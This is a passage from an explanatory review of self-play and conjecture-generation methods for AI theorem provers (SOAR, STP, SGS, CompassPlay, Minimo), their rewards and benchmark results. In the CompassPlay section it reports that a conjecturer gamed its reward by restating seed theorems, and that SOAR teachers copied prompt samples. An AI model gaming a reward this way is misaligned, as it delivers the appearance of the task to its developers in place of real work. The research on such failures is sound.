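Gauthier and Urban (2025), in *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, used the simplest such test, counting a proposal as useful if an automatic prover can solve a given problem with its help. Their 16,197 problems come from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Each problem is to prove that two programs, one short and one fast, produce the same sequence. An earlier self-learning system of theirs wrote both programs.

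For the sequence 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, … the short program adds up the numbers from 0 to *x*. If we call this sum *v*(*x*), the fast program computes (*x*² + *x*)/2. A proof that the two agree for every *x* needs induction, and the hard part is to find a property that carries over from each number to the next. Such a property is an induction predicate. Here a suitable one is

*x*² + *x* = 2*v*(*x*)

It holds for 0, since both sides are 0. If it holds for *x*, then moving to *x* + 1 adds 2(*x* + 1) to both sides, so it holds for *x* + 1 as well. Halving both sides then shows that the programs agree.

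One round of training goes as follows:

1. A small neural network reads each problem and writes 240 proposals, each a predicate or a list of predicates.
2. The system adds the principle of induction for the proposed predicates to the problem and gives it to z3, an automatic prover, for a fifth of a second per attempt.
3. If z3 finds a proof, the system tries to remove predicates one after another to find out which ones the proof needs.
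4. The system keeps the shortest solution found so far for each problem, and in later runs also the fastest. The network trains on these.

A false predicate can't lead to a false proof. The added principle only states that *if* the predicate holds for 0 and carries over from each number to the next, it holds for all natural numbers, and that is true of any predicate.

A search without a network solved the first 2,506 problems. Over about three months of training, the total rose to 5,565. Three standard provers, including z3, together solved 2,265 with up to 60 seconds per problem. But the 5,565 total includes every problem solved at any time during those months, so the comparison favors the self-learning system. In its best single round, the network solved 5,372 problems using at most 48 seconds of z3 time on each, though it had already trained on solutions to many of them.

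Induction predicates designed by people are a stronger baseline. The simplest just states that the two programs agree at *x*, and others add that they also agree at the next few numbers. With these predicates and the standard provers' own strategies, Gauthier and Urban solved 5,079 problems. The two approaches together solved 6,351, including 1,272 that only the self-learning system solved and 786 that only the manual methods solved.

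One of the network's discoveries shows how a useful idea can spread. It concerned pairs of sequences such as *v* = 1, 15, 85, … and *w* = 7, 35, 175, …, where

*v*(*x* + 1) = *v*(*x*) + 2*w*(*x*)

For example, 15 = 1 + 14 and 85 = 15 + 70. The pattern contains none of the numbers in the two programs, so the same text works for many problems. It appeared in 1 solution at round 42 of the first run, in 5 at round 44 and in 25 at round 46.

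Padding a solution gains nothing in this system, because step 3 removes unnecessary predicates and step 4 favors short solutions. The weakness is that a proposal counts only if it completes a proof at once, so a predicate that brings z3 close to a proof receives no more reward than a useless one. The test also does not measure what the network learns from a predicate, which is the second kind of usefulness.

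### How SOAR rewards a teacher

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR, a system in which a teacher writes practice problems and a student trains on them. SOAR rewards the teacher for the student's measured improvement on a separate set of hard problems, which the teacher never sees. The system works with mathematics in ordinary language and has no proof checker. The teacher writes an answer to each of its problems, and software checks only whether the student's final answer matches it.

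For a set *X* of practice problems, the reward is

*R*(*X*) = Acc(*θ*′, *Q*) − Acc(*θ*, *Q*)

Here *Q* is a sample of 64 hard problems, *θ* and *θ*′ are the student before and after training on *X*, and Acc is the share of *Q* that the student answers correctly.

SOAR consists of two loops, one inside the other. Each step of the outer loop trains the teacher:

1. The teacher writes 256 problems with answers, which the system divides into four sets of 64.
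2. The inner loop trains four copies of the student on each set, for ten updates per copy.
3. The system tests every copy on the 64 hard problems and averages the rewards of the four copies that trained on the same set.
4. The teacher trains to write more problems like those in the better sets. All 64 problems in a set receive the same reward.
5. The student goes back to its earlier weights, unless it has earned a promotion.

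Promotion lets improvements accumulate. If the average reward over the last three steps exceeds 0.01, the system picks the problem set with the highest reward and adds its problems to a permanent collection. Of the four students trained on that set, one with the median result becomes the new starting point.

Suppose that the starting student solves one of the 64 hard problems, and the four sets turn out like this:

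| Set | Hard problems solved by its four students | Average | Reward | Difference from the other sets' average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.016 | +0.005 |
| B | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | −0.004 | −0.021 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.25 | 0.004 | −0.010 |
| D | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.031 | +0.026 |

The teacher learns from the last column. Set C helped its students slightly, but less than the other sets did on average, so the teacher becomes less likely to write such problems. The average reward in this step is about 0.012. If the previous two steps had similar averages, the system promotes a student from set D that solved three hard problems. After that, a set whose students solve three hard problems gets no reward, so the teacher has to find problems that help a better student.

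In one run, the reward rose steadily from step 18 to step 27, which led to a promotion. It then dropped, as expected, and a second promotion came only after another rise between steps 80 and 86.

### What SOAR achieved

The teacher and student both started as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. Sundaram and colleagues drew the hard problems from two collections of competition mathematics, MATH and HARP, and kept only those that this model had failed in all 128 attempts. That left 719 from MATH and 1,428 from HARP. They used half of each set for training and rewards and the other half for the final test.

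They then trained new students on the hard training problems, with or without extra practice problems. The table gives the average share of test problems that a student solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Plus problems from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Plus new problems from SOAR's trained teacher | 19.1% | 11.2% |
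| Plus the problems SOAR collected at promotions | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Plus 6,750 human-written problems from MATH | 22.0% | 16.2% |

The untrained model solves some of these problems, since failing 128 times doesn't prove that it can't solve a problem. Single-attempt success rates are much lower. The collected problems raised them from 0.5% to 1.7% on MATH and from 0.4% to 0.7% on HARP. On MATH, SOAR still got most of the benefit of 6,750 human-written problems from at most 256 of its own. The student reached only 12.4% when given four times as many attempts per problem but no extra problems.

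The practice problems also helped on a third collection, OlympiadBench, which was not used to calculate the rewards. The share there rose from 6.9% to 10.6% with the problems collected for MATH and to 12.0% with those collected for HARP.

The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems itself. So a model can learn to write helpful exercises for problems it can't solve, even if it doesn't get better at solving them.

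### Measured progress against difficulty

Sundaram and colleagues call their reward "grounded" and contrast it with "intrinsic" rewards, by which they mainly mean rewards for difficulty. The usual distinction is less clear-cut here because SOAR's reward depends on the learner's progress, but that progress is measured on problems set by people.

For comparison, they trained three teachers in the same way but with Absolute Zero's difficulty formula. Students made little or no progress on any of the three collections with one teacher's problems, while another teacher's problems were highly effective. SOAR's teachers gave much more consistent results.

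The teachers rewarded for difficulty also wrote much more uniform problems. Sundaram and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a collection contains. For samples of 128 problems, the untrained teacher scored about 35, SOAR's teachers 32 to 35, and the teachers rewarded for difficulty 11. A narrow set probably prepares a student for fewer of the hard problems than a varied one, even if both are equally difficult.

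This comparison put the difficulty reward at a disadvantage, though. Every problem received the average score of its set of 64, as in SOAR, whereas SGS and Absolute Zero score each problem separately. A difficulty reward can be computed for each problem without extra computation, and averaging makes it harder for the teacher to learn which problems earned the reward. The results on MATH also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points around the difficulty reward's 14.1% and 3.7 around SOAR's 19.1%. With only three teachers, one of which failed, the size of SOAR's advantage remains quite uncertain.

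A comparison with an untrained teacher is just as important, because the original model may already write useful problems, and sometimes it did. On MATH and HARP, its best students did about as well as SOAR's best, so the reward seems mainly to have made the teacher write good practice problems more reliably. On OlympiadBench, the two teachers' results overlapped more.

### Practice problems with wrong answers

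SOAR's practice problems were often faulty. Sundaram and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assess them. By its assessment, only 32.8% of the problems collected at promotions had a correct answer, and 64.6% were well posed, meaning complete and solvable. One problem was to find "the value of x" in an equation, but it only defined a function, *f*(*x*) = (*x*² + 1)/(*x* − 1), and gave the answer 2.

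The teachers rewarded for difficulty gave correct answers to 55.5% of their problems, yet their students did worse than SOAR's. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that clear and varied questions matter more than correct answers for a student that has stopped improving. Wrong answers evidently didn't prevent learning. But the two sets of problems differed greatly in variety, so the comparison doesn't show how much better SOAR's students would have done with the same questions and correct answers.

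It is also unclear how this would carry over to formal proof, where a faulty practice problem would usually produce no training data instead of misleading data.

### The price of measuring improvement

A difficulty reward needs only some attempts at the problem, which the system usually makes anyway. SOAR, by contrast, trains 16 students for each step of the teacher, or 3,200 over 200 steps. A run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 high-end GPUs, or about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, for a rather small model.

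Even with all this computing, the reward is coarse. Each additional hard problem a student solves raises that student's reward by 1/64, or about 0.016. If luck alone typically moves a student's result by one problem, averaging four students halves this error to about 0.008, which is still twice the reward of set C in the example. Promotion is less sensitive to luck because it depends on an average over 12 sets and 48 students. However, the choice of the best set will favour sets that were lucky.

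All 64 problems in a set share one reward, so the reward also doesn't directly identify which ones helped. A useless problem in a good set gets the same reward as the one that produced the improvement. The reward reflects only what ten updates can achieve (slightly more after a promotion), so a problem gets no credit for benefits that appear much later.

SOAR also needs people to supply hard problems with reliable answers, but the problems can't be too hard. If no student ever solved any of them, every set would earn 0 and the teacher would have nothing to learn from. Even before training, Llama solved 7.5% of its "unsolvable" MATH problems in 32 new attempts. Open research problems would probably give no signal.

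### Estimating usefulness in Lean

Among approaches for formal proofs, *CompassPlay* comes closest to a learning-progress reward. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of training on a conjecture without doing the training. The gradient of a model's error on a solution is the direction of change in the model's weights that increases the error fastest, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If the gradients for two problems point in similar directions, a small training step on one should also reduce the error on the other.

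Let *g* be the gradient for a proof of the conjecture, and *g*<sub>ref</sub> the gradient for a reference solution. A small training step of size *η* on the conjecture lowers the reference error by about

*η* ⟨*g*, *g*<sub>ref</sub>⟩

where the brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the matching entries and add the results. With only two weights, *g* = (3, 4) and *g*<sub>ref</sub> = (4, 3) give 12 + 12 = 24, so a step of 0.01 would lower the error by about 0.24. The system divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients, here 5 and 5. The resulting reward of 0.96 depends only on how well the directions agree. A conjecture whose gradient was (−3, 4) would get 0, since −12 + 12 = 0.

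In Lean, the conjecturer starts from a seed, a target that the prover has already solved, and the reference is the prover's own proof of that seed. The conjecturer can match this reference most easily by restating the seed. By round 75, without a penalty for copying, 96% of the conjectures that qualified for a reward were near copies of their seeds, many with only the names changed. In early trials of SOAR, teachers also often copied sample questions from their prompt, so its designers removed the samples. *CompassPlay* instead multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the overlap with the seed grows, which kept copies below 0.5% from round 60 on.

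With this correction, the prover solved 2,031 of the 3,323 targets after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 under a difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 after 93 rounds, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. The final difference of 21 targets is small, and each method ran only once, so a repeat could reverse the order. Rewarding novelty alone did slightly worse than rewarding difficulty, which suggests that the gradients helped.

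This reward also doesn't test usefulness for unsolved problems. A conjecture scores well if training on it would strengthen a proof that the prover has already found, which may or may not help with similar targets.

*CompassPlay*'s experiments with programming tasks come closer to SOAR's idea, because they used a fixed reference set of 32 mathematics problems that the task-writing model never saw. Over three runs, average accuracy on other mathematics problems was 50.4%, compared with 47.7% using Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. The gap is about as large as the variation between runs.

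The same study rebuilt SOAR for these programming tasks. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, more than the 95 for a full *CompassPlay* run of 200 steps, and left the model less accurate than before training. In each step, the 256 proposed tasks had only two to four different reward values among them. This was a single run with a tenth of SOAR's usual number of steps and five changes to the original method, so it is better evidence of how much computing measured improvement requires than of what such a reward could achieve with enough computing.

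## How far the provers improve on human-written problems

A prover may get better at proving generated conjectures only because it has adapted to the kind of statement its conjecturer produces. Researchers therefore test it on human-written problems to see whether it has improved on those too.

### Minimo on textbook exercises

Minimo's library is fixed, so a fair test needs theorems with manageable proofs directly from the axioms. Poesia and colleagues took 35 theorems of propositional logic from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*. For arithmetic, they used ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches people Lean by having them prove basic facts about numbers. They allowed each search 2,000 expansions, twice as many as in training.

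The share of theorems proved rose on both sets over the five rounds. Only the final version proved four of the logic theorems, including the "currying law": if *A* and *B* together imply *C*, then *A* implies that *B* implies *C*. In arithmetic, only the final version proved that

succ(*n*) + *m* = succ(*n* + *m*)

where succ(*n*) is the number after *n*. The proof requires induction on the right variable. Minimo's axioms define addition through the second number, so induction on *m* works. When *m* is 0, both sides are succ(*n*), and raising *m* by one puts one more succ around each side. Induction on *n* starts with the case succ(0) + *m*, which the axioms can't simplify while *m* is unknown, so this case needs an induction of its own.

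Minimo was not trained on human theorems, so it must have learned to prove these from its own problems. But they are beginners' exercises, and each level of the game counts for 10 percentage points. Poesia and colleagues call the test small, and it compares Minimo only with earlier versions of itself. Failed searches also gave the prover hundreds of true statements to train on, and the test doesn't show whether the prover learned more by aiming for hard conjectures than it would have from random ones.

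### STP against expert iteration

In its best-known result, STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, the collection from which it also drew its seeds, counting every statement it proved at any time during training. The previous best was 13.2%, by InternLM2.5-StepProver, which used expert iteration. But that system also had a different starting model and built its proofs step by step, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to STP's conjecturer.

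Dong and Ma also made a fairer comparison, in which expert iteration began with STP's starting model and had the same number of proof attempts per round. STP still proved more of the human-written statements, with half as many attempts at each. If 70,000 statements are still unproved, for example, expert iteration makes 64 attempts at each, or 4.48 million in total. STP makes 32 attempts at each and another 32 at each of up to 70,000 conjectures, for at most the same total. Writing the conjectures takes almost no additional compute.

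The main plot compares STP with a rather weak form of expert iteration, which tries only unproved statements and retrains from the starting model every round. A better version also tries the statements it has already proved and keeps at most 16 proofs of each for training. This version narrowed the gap, but STP stayed ahead.

The Isabelle experiments used the better version throughout. Dong and Ma started with Llemma-7b, a general mathematical model, and ran STP for 58 rounds. They then took two checkpoints from this run and continued training each one separately with STP and with expert iteration. STP outperformed expert iteration from both checkpoints. This is probably the best evidence that the conjecturer itself helps, because both methods started from the same model.

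All these results are about statements that the system was trying to prove during training, though.

### STP on problems outside its training

Dong and Ma also tested on three standard benchmarks. MiniF2F consists mostly of high-school contest problems, half of them (244) reserved for testing. ProofNet contains college-level problems, and PutnamBench comes from the Putnam Competition, a notoriously hard contest for North American undergraduates. The table shows the share of test problems for which at least one of 3,200 attempts succeeded.

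| Model | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| STP's starting model | 53.3% | 21.0% |
| The same model after its developers' reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 22.0% |
| STP trained without the benchmarks' validation problems | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| STP, main run | 65.0% | 23.9% |

On miniF2F, the main run solved about 29 more problems than the starting model, a gain of 11.7 percentage points. With 128 attempts per problem, STP solved 61.2%, slightly more than the reinforcement-learning version solved with 102,400. On PutnamBench, STP solved 7 of 644 problems with 128 attempts each and 8 with 3,200, compared with a previous best of 6.

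The starting model had already trained on many Lean proofs and could solve more than half of miniF2F, so most of STP's final score there isn't due to self-play. The main run also trained on the validation problems, which are separate from the test problems but similar to them. In its second half, the run also steered the conjecturer towards the validation problems.

Dong and Ma therefore report a run whose self-play used only LeanWorkbook. The model still improved by 7.8 points on miniF2F, which means much of the gain doesn't depend on practising with the validation problems, although the starting model had seen them in earlier training. This run was also half as long as the main one, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

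The gain on ProofNet was much smaller. Without the validation problems, STP improved by only 2.1 points with 3,200 attempts, and with 128 attempts it did no better than the reinforcement-learning version. This may be because STP's conjectures start from LeanWorkbook problems, which are probably closer to high-school contests than to college courses. Dong and Ma hoped that conjecturing would let a prover go beyond the level of its problem collection, but these scores offer little evidence that it did.

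The benchmark table also lacks a model that had as much extra training as STP but no conjecturer. STP made about 241 million proof attempts in its main run. Expert iteration with an equal budget would be the natural comparison, but Dong and Ma report its results only for LeanWorkbook.

One experiment tested whether the proofs of conjectures are useful training data in their own right. When the final retraining left out these proofs and kept those of human-written statements, the score with 128 attempts fell from 61.2% to 58.3% on miniF2F and from 19.5% to 17.4% on ProofNet.

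The conjectures directly contributed 2 to 3 points. They probably contributed more than that indirectly, because practice on conjectures helped the prover find some of the other proofs. The experiment can't measure this, since both models trained on proofs that self-play had found.

The 28.5% would be higher if LeanWorkbook didn't contain many false statements. STP proved between 42% and 74% of the provable statements, based on Dong and Ma's estimate of how many there are. The range is wide because the estimate relies on a hand check of only 20 statements.

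### SGS on 3,323 hard problems

Bailey and colleagues asked how many problems from a fixed list a system can solve if it trains for long enough. They first removed problems that were too easy, which were those that the STP prover solved in more than four of eight attempts or that Kimina-Prover-Preview, a 72-billion-parameter model, solved in more than two of eight. They also removed problems that Kimina-Prover-Preview could disprove. After random sampling and a last check for false statements, 3,323 problems remained.

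Bailey and colleagues count how many of these targets their system solved at any time during training. This is a sensible measure for somebody who wants those particular theorems proved, but it gives little indication of how the system would do on other problems, and they report no scores on a separate test set. *CompassPlay*'s Lean results have the same limitation.

The baseline was strong. Bailey and colleagues tried three ways of training the prover without a conjecturer, tuned the learning rate of each, and compared SGS with the best. After about 4 million model outputs, this baseline had solved 1,977 targets, or 59.5%. The S-shaped curve behind their estimated ceilings is

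*R*(*C*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

Here *R*(*C*) is the share solved after *C* outputs, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the share at the start, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the number of outputs at which the share is halfway between *R*<sub>0</sub> and *A*, and *B* sets how sharply the curve bends. The fitted ceiling for SGS was 7% higher than for the baseline.

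Such ceilings can be hard to estimate precisely. For example, two curves might both start at 40% and have *B* = 1, but one has a ceiling of 67% and reaches its midpoint after 1 million outputs, while the other has a ceiling of 70% and reaches its midpoint after 1.5 million. After 4 million outputs, they stand at 61.6% and 61.8%, so a little noise in the data would make it difficult to tell which curve a system is on. When Bailey and colleagues removed the last 30% of the data from the main SGS run, its estimated ceiling fell by 1.6%.

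In fewer than 80 rounds, SGS solved more targets than the baseline's estimated maximum, so its advantage doesn't depend on extrapolating its own results. By a rough count, this took 3 to 3.5 million outputs, fewer than the baseline used in its whole run. A larger budget therefore can't explain the result, though another run of either method might give somewhat different numbers.

The difference in budgets matters more for the 1,346 targets that the baseline never solved. SGS solved almost 10% of them, or about 130, but it had generated 8 million outputs by then, while the baseline had stopped at 4 million. The selection also favours SGS, because these are the problems that one run of the baseline failed to solve, and a second run would probably solve a few of them by luck. Still, SGS made steady progress on them from the start of training, well before it had used more computing than the baseline.

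Bailey and colleagues also compared SGS with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost 100 times as large as the 7-billion-parameter model that SGS trained. After 6.3 million outputs, SGS had solved more targets than the large model did with four attempts at each. By then, SGS must have made roughly 900 or more attempts at every target, learning from its successes as it went. The result shows that a small model can make a lot of progress on a fixed list of problems if it keeps training on them, but not that it is the better prover in general.

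SGS also overtook STP on these targets after about 1 million outputs. Bailey and colleagues ran STP's published code with the learning rate that had worked best for expert iteration, but they may have tuned STP less than its designers would have.

If practice problems help with their particular targets, the prover should do more useful practice shortly before it solves a target. Bailey and colleagues looked for this pattern in the last 300 targets that SGS solved. They divided the rounds before each solution into ten equal periods and counted how often the target's practice problem was suitable for training. Practice problems were suitable more often in the periods closer to the solution.

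This fits the idea of stepping stones, but there is a simpler explanation. The prover and the conjecturer were both improving, so the share of suitable practice problems may have risen for every target, including those that SGS never solved. A comparison with the unsolved targets would help to separate the two explanations. Better evidence for stepping stones comes from the experiment that removed the targets from the conjecturer's prompt, after which self-play did no better than the baseline. This result also means that SGS's advantage depends partly on people, who wrote the target problems that guide the conjecturer.

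### Formal provers at the end of 2026

STP's benchmark scores were records for provers that write a whole proof at once, but later systems have surpassed them. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists miniF2F results of 88.9% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025 and 99.6% for Seed-Prover that July, with one problem missed out of 244. The systems used very different amounts of computing and sometimes different versions of the problems, so small differences between scores mean little, but the gap between STP's 65% and Seed-Prover's 99.6% is far too large for that to matter.

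Small models have improved as well. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 89.8% on a corrected version of miniF2F for a 4-billion-parameter model given 2,048 attempts per problem. On ProofNet, Wizwand's *theorem proving* page, which collects benchmark scores, lists 47.3% for LongCat-Flash-Prover with 32 attempts, about twice what STP scored with 3,200.

Results on PutnamBench changed even more. When George Tsoukalas presented the benchmark on the Lean community's chat forum in July 2024, the methods his team had tested had together solved only one of its 640 Lean problems. The benchmark has since grown to 672 problems, and Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *Numina Fuse* that several systems have solved all of them.

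Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that its system, Aleph, spent an average of about six hours and $74 per problem, and $1,469 on the most expensive one. Aleph found 28 formal statements that didn't match the original English problems, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all its corrections. Its successful proofs averaged 924 lines of Lean and 18 theorems or lemmas. STP had to write each proof in one go, in at most 1,024 tokens, so it couldn't have produced proofs that long however good its conjectures were.

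Researchers have moved on to harder tests. ProofBench, which Epoch AI tracks, uses 100 private problems at graduate or advanced undergraduate level. Axiom Prover leads Lean's own leaderboard for hard formalization problems, with 264 solved.

Formal provers also work on open problems. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reported that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. In September, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by constructing a fluid flow whose velocity becomes infinite in finite time under a smooth force. Jiang and colleagues record that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check the proof in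 Lean.

### Whether the strongest provers train on their own conjectures

There is little published evidence that self-play like STP's produced these advances. STP is the only system in Jiang and colleagues' table of miniF2F results whose method they describe as self-play. The other trained provers learned mainly from human problems translated into Lean, from reinforcement learning that rewarded proofs the proof assistant accepted, and from breaking hard theorems into smaller goals.

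Many recent systems use a general-purpose model instead of training a special prover. They give the model access to Lean and a search tool for Lean's library, then let it write, test and repair proofs over many steps. Asher and colleagues tried seven such models on 52 lemmas from four completed Lean projects, with one attempt per lemma. Every model proved at least 45, and one proved all 52. The cost per solved lemma ranged from 4 to 53 cents. The lemmas were too easy to rank the models, but the results show that much routine proving no longer needs a specially trained prover. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that, on harder problems, a basic agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean also solved the nine Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest.

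Some systems make up practice problems. AlphaProof trains on variants of a problem while trying to solve it, and a version of Kimina-Prover that also learned at test time solved 92.2% of miniF2F. *Pythagoras-Prover* mutates existing Lean statements to produce new ones. But a system can generate variants without rewarding a conjecturer for choosing good ones, so these results aren't evidence that the rewards in STP or SGS help.

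It's also possible that some leading developers use self-play and haven't said so. Kripner and Straka (2026) point out in *NanoProof* that the developers of the stronger open-weight provers (trained models that anyone can download) release neither their training data nor training pipeline. Companies that sell general-purpose models usually disclose even less.

Today's systems constantly propose lemmas. When Aleph splits a Putnam problem into 18 smaller statements, each one is a conjecture until Lean accepts its proof. These lemmas are useful if they help finish the current proof, whereas STP's conjectures are useful if they make good training data. A system could propose both kinds. Bailey and colleagues see no reason why SGS couldn't train an agent that works in many steps, but they tested it only on a prover that writes each proof in one go. It is therefore an open question whether self-made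 practice problems would still help a prover that already solves all of PutnamBench.

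## How the chosen problems compare with those mathematicians single out

STP imitates mathematicians, who develop their subject partly by posing conjectures and exercises for themselves. But STP's conjectures only have to train the prover, and they may do that even if mathematicians would find them dull.

### Three of STP's better conjectures

Dong and Ma published three conjectures from the last round of STP's main Lean run to show their quality. They picked the three by hand, and rounds averaged about 75,000 conjectures, so these are probably much better than most.

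The first started from a seed theorem about numbers *x* between 0 and 1:

1 + *x*² ≤ (1 + *x*)²

The conjecture is that for every whole number *n* ≥ 1,

(1 + *x*)<sup>2*n*</sup> ≥ 1 + *x*<sup>*n*</sup>

This is harder because it covers infinitely many exponents, but it can still be proved by the seed's method, by multiplying out the bracket and dropping terms that can't be negative. The bound is also very loose. For *x* = 1 and *n* = 5, it reduces to 1,024 ≥ 2.

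In the second example, the seed is the fact that *n* − 1 divides *n*<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 (for instance, 6 divides 7³ − 1 = 342). The conjecture is that dividing *x*<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 by *x* − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The seed already implies that the remainder is 0, so the conjecture is weaker than a known fact. Dong and Ma call it somewhat unusual and doubt that any dataset would include it, though they suggest it may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

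The third seed is a sum with infinitely many terms, each a quarter of the one before. It starts with √5/4 and adds up to √5/3. The conjecture replaces √5/4 with any number *a* that is greater than 0 and at most 1:

*a* + *a*/4 + *a*/16 + … = *a*/(1 − 1/4)

Mathematicians very often replace a particular number with a variable. But the conjecture puts an unnecessary upper limit on *a* and keeps the ratio at 1/4, whereas the textbook formula, *a*/(1 − *r*), covers every ratio *r* between −1 and 1.

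### What mathematicians look for

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) describes pure mathematics as a small framework of concepts and results from which people can rebuild the rest. A result is interesting if it deserves a place in that framework. Scientists who use mathematics may instead judge a result by what it lets them model or compute.

*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on history. Mathematicians create concepts to solve particular problems, and some become central because they unify things that had seemed unrelated. For centuries, people looked for formulas like the quadratic formula for equations of higher degree. The Abel–Ruffini theorem ended the search by showing that no such general formula exists for degree five or higher. Its proof needed new ideas, such as a group that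 acts on the solutions of an equation, and these ideas were perhaps more important than the theorem.

Difficulty is a poor measure of this kind of value. Gangloff points out that Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines, while a routine calculation can need a long proof. A reformulation that adds no new fact is valuable if it shortens many other proofs. A dull generalization is new, but its proof is a routine adaptation of the old one. STP's first and third examples are probably dull generalizations.

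### Which theorems mathlib's contributors single out

To find out what mathematicians value in practice, Gangloff looked at 237,115 theorems in mathlib and recorded three ways in which people single them out:

- **Marked:** the documentation at the top of a file lists the theorem among the main results (3,205 theorems).
- **Listed:** the theorem appears on one of four curated lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems.
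- **Named:** its description gives it a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" (1,684 theorems).

The three groups barely overlap. For each, Gangloff fitted a formula that scores theorems by a weighted sum of features, such as statement length and proof size, and tested it on files not used for the fit.

The measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Each theorem that people singled out is paired with each theorem from the same area that they didn't, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the singled-out theorem scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two singled-out theorems score 9 and 4, and three others score 7, 3 and 1, then the 9 is higher than all three and the 4 is higher than two, so the AUROC is five out of six, or about 0.83.

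| Score based on | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of proof divided by size of statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features known once the theorem has a proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| A language model's rating of the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
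| All features known in advance, plus the rating | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The combination of features does better than any single feature. The formula favours theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements and rest on a deep chain of results from several areas. Using one set of weights for all three groups works nearly as well as using separate weights for each.

Adding a theorem's later use to the features known in advance changes the AUROC by at most 0.003, so a system for picking out promising theorems wouldn't have to wait to see how people used them. Many heavily used theorems are technical lemmas that nobody finds interesting, and a deep theorem may have few direct uses in the library, so this result is compatible with mathematicians valuing work that others build on.

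It would still make many mistakes. At an AUROC of 0.78, an average main result in an area with 10,000 theorems would rank below about 2,200 theorems that nobody marked. The study also included only theorems that somebody had thought worth adding to mathlib. A conjecturer writes many statements that nobody would add, and the features might work better or worse on those.

### What the study implies for rewards and filters

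Gangloff also tested a prover's pass rate, the quantity behind most difficulty rewards. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the model SGS started from, made 32 attempts at each of 8,539 theorems. It proved 8.2% of the singled-out theorems at least once, compared with 17.5% of otherwise similar theorems and 38.1% of random ones. The singled-out theorems are therefore harder, but pass rate alone identified them poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.56, partly because most theorems tied at a pass rate of zero. A difficulty reward based on this prover would have given a conjecturer zero for more than 90% of the singled-out theorems.

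STP's filter against contrived statements uses almost the same ratio as the first row of the table. A ratio that ranks about two thirds of pairs correctly is reasonable for a filter, especially one that drops only the lowest fifth, but it would be a poor way to choose the best conjectures. It could also stop working if designers rewarded it directly, since a conjecturer could learn to write short statements that need long, routine calculations.

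The two ratios also measure proofs differently. Dong and Ma use the length of the proof the model writes, while Gangloff uses the size of the full proof object that Lean checks. A single Lean command can generate a very large proof object, so STP might drop a conjecture that scores well on Gangloff's ratio.

STP writes conjectures from seed theorems, which also requires choosing between close variants. To test how well the formula makes this choice, Gangloff had a language model write duller versions of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, including special cases and weaker claims, and kept the versions that a prover could prove. A typical group had six candidates. The formula ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, against 21% for guessing. This result excludes features based on the preceding text in the file, which gave the answer away because that text leads up to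 the real theorem.

Even that small gain was misleading. When Gangloff fitted the formula to data without special cases and then tested it on them, it ranked the special case above the real theorem in 84% of pairs. The formula apparently reflected how the language model constructs variants. The features can help separate an important theorem from an ordinary lemma, but they give a conjecturer little help in deciding which version of a theorem to state.

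### Learning which concepts to explore

Minimo, STP and SGS all work with definitions that people supplied. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a system that also makes new definitions by applying fixed rules to the concepts it already has. One rule turns the relation "*x* times *z* equals *y*" into "there is a *z* such that *x* times *z* equals *y*", meaning that *x* divides *y*. Another can turn divisibility into the number of divisors of *y* by counting solutions. Further rules combine definitions into conjectures. In the number theory experiments, the automatic prover z3 tries to prove or disprove them.

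The number of possible steps grows very quickly, so the system needs to score which concepts are worth developing. It does this with a short Python program, which it improves by evolution. A language model writes variations on the best programs so far, and each variation guides the system through several short explorations. The system keeps the programs whose explorations reach the most entries on a list of known concepts and theorems. A concept can therefore deserve a high score because of what it leads to, even if it isn't on the list itself.

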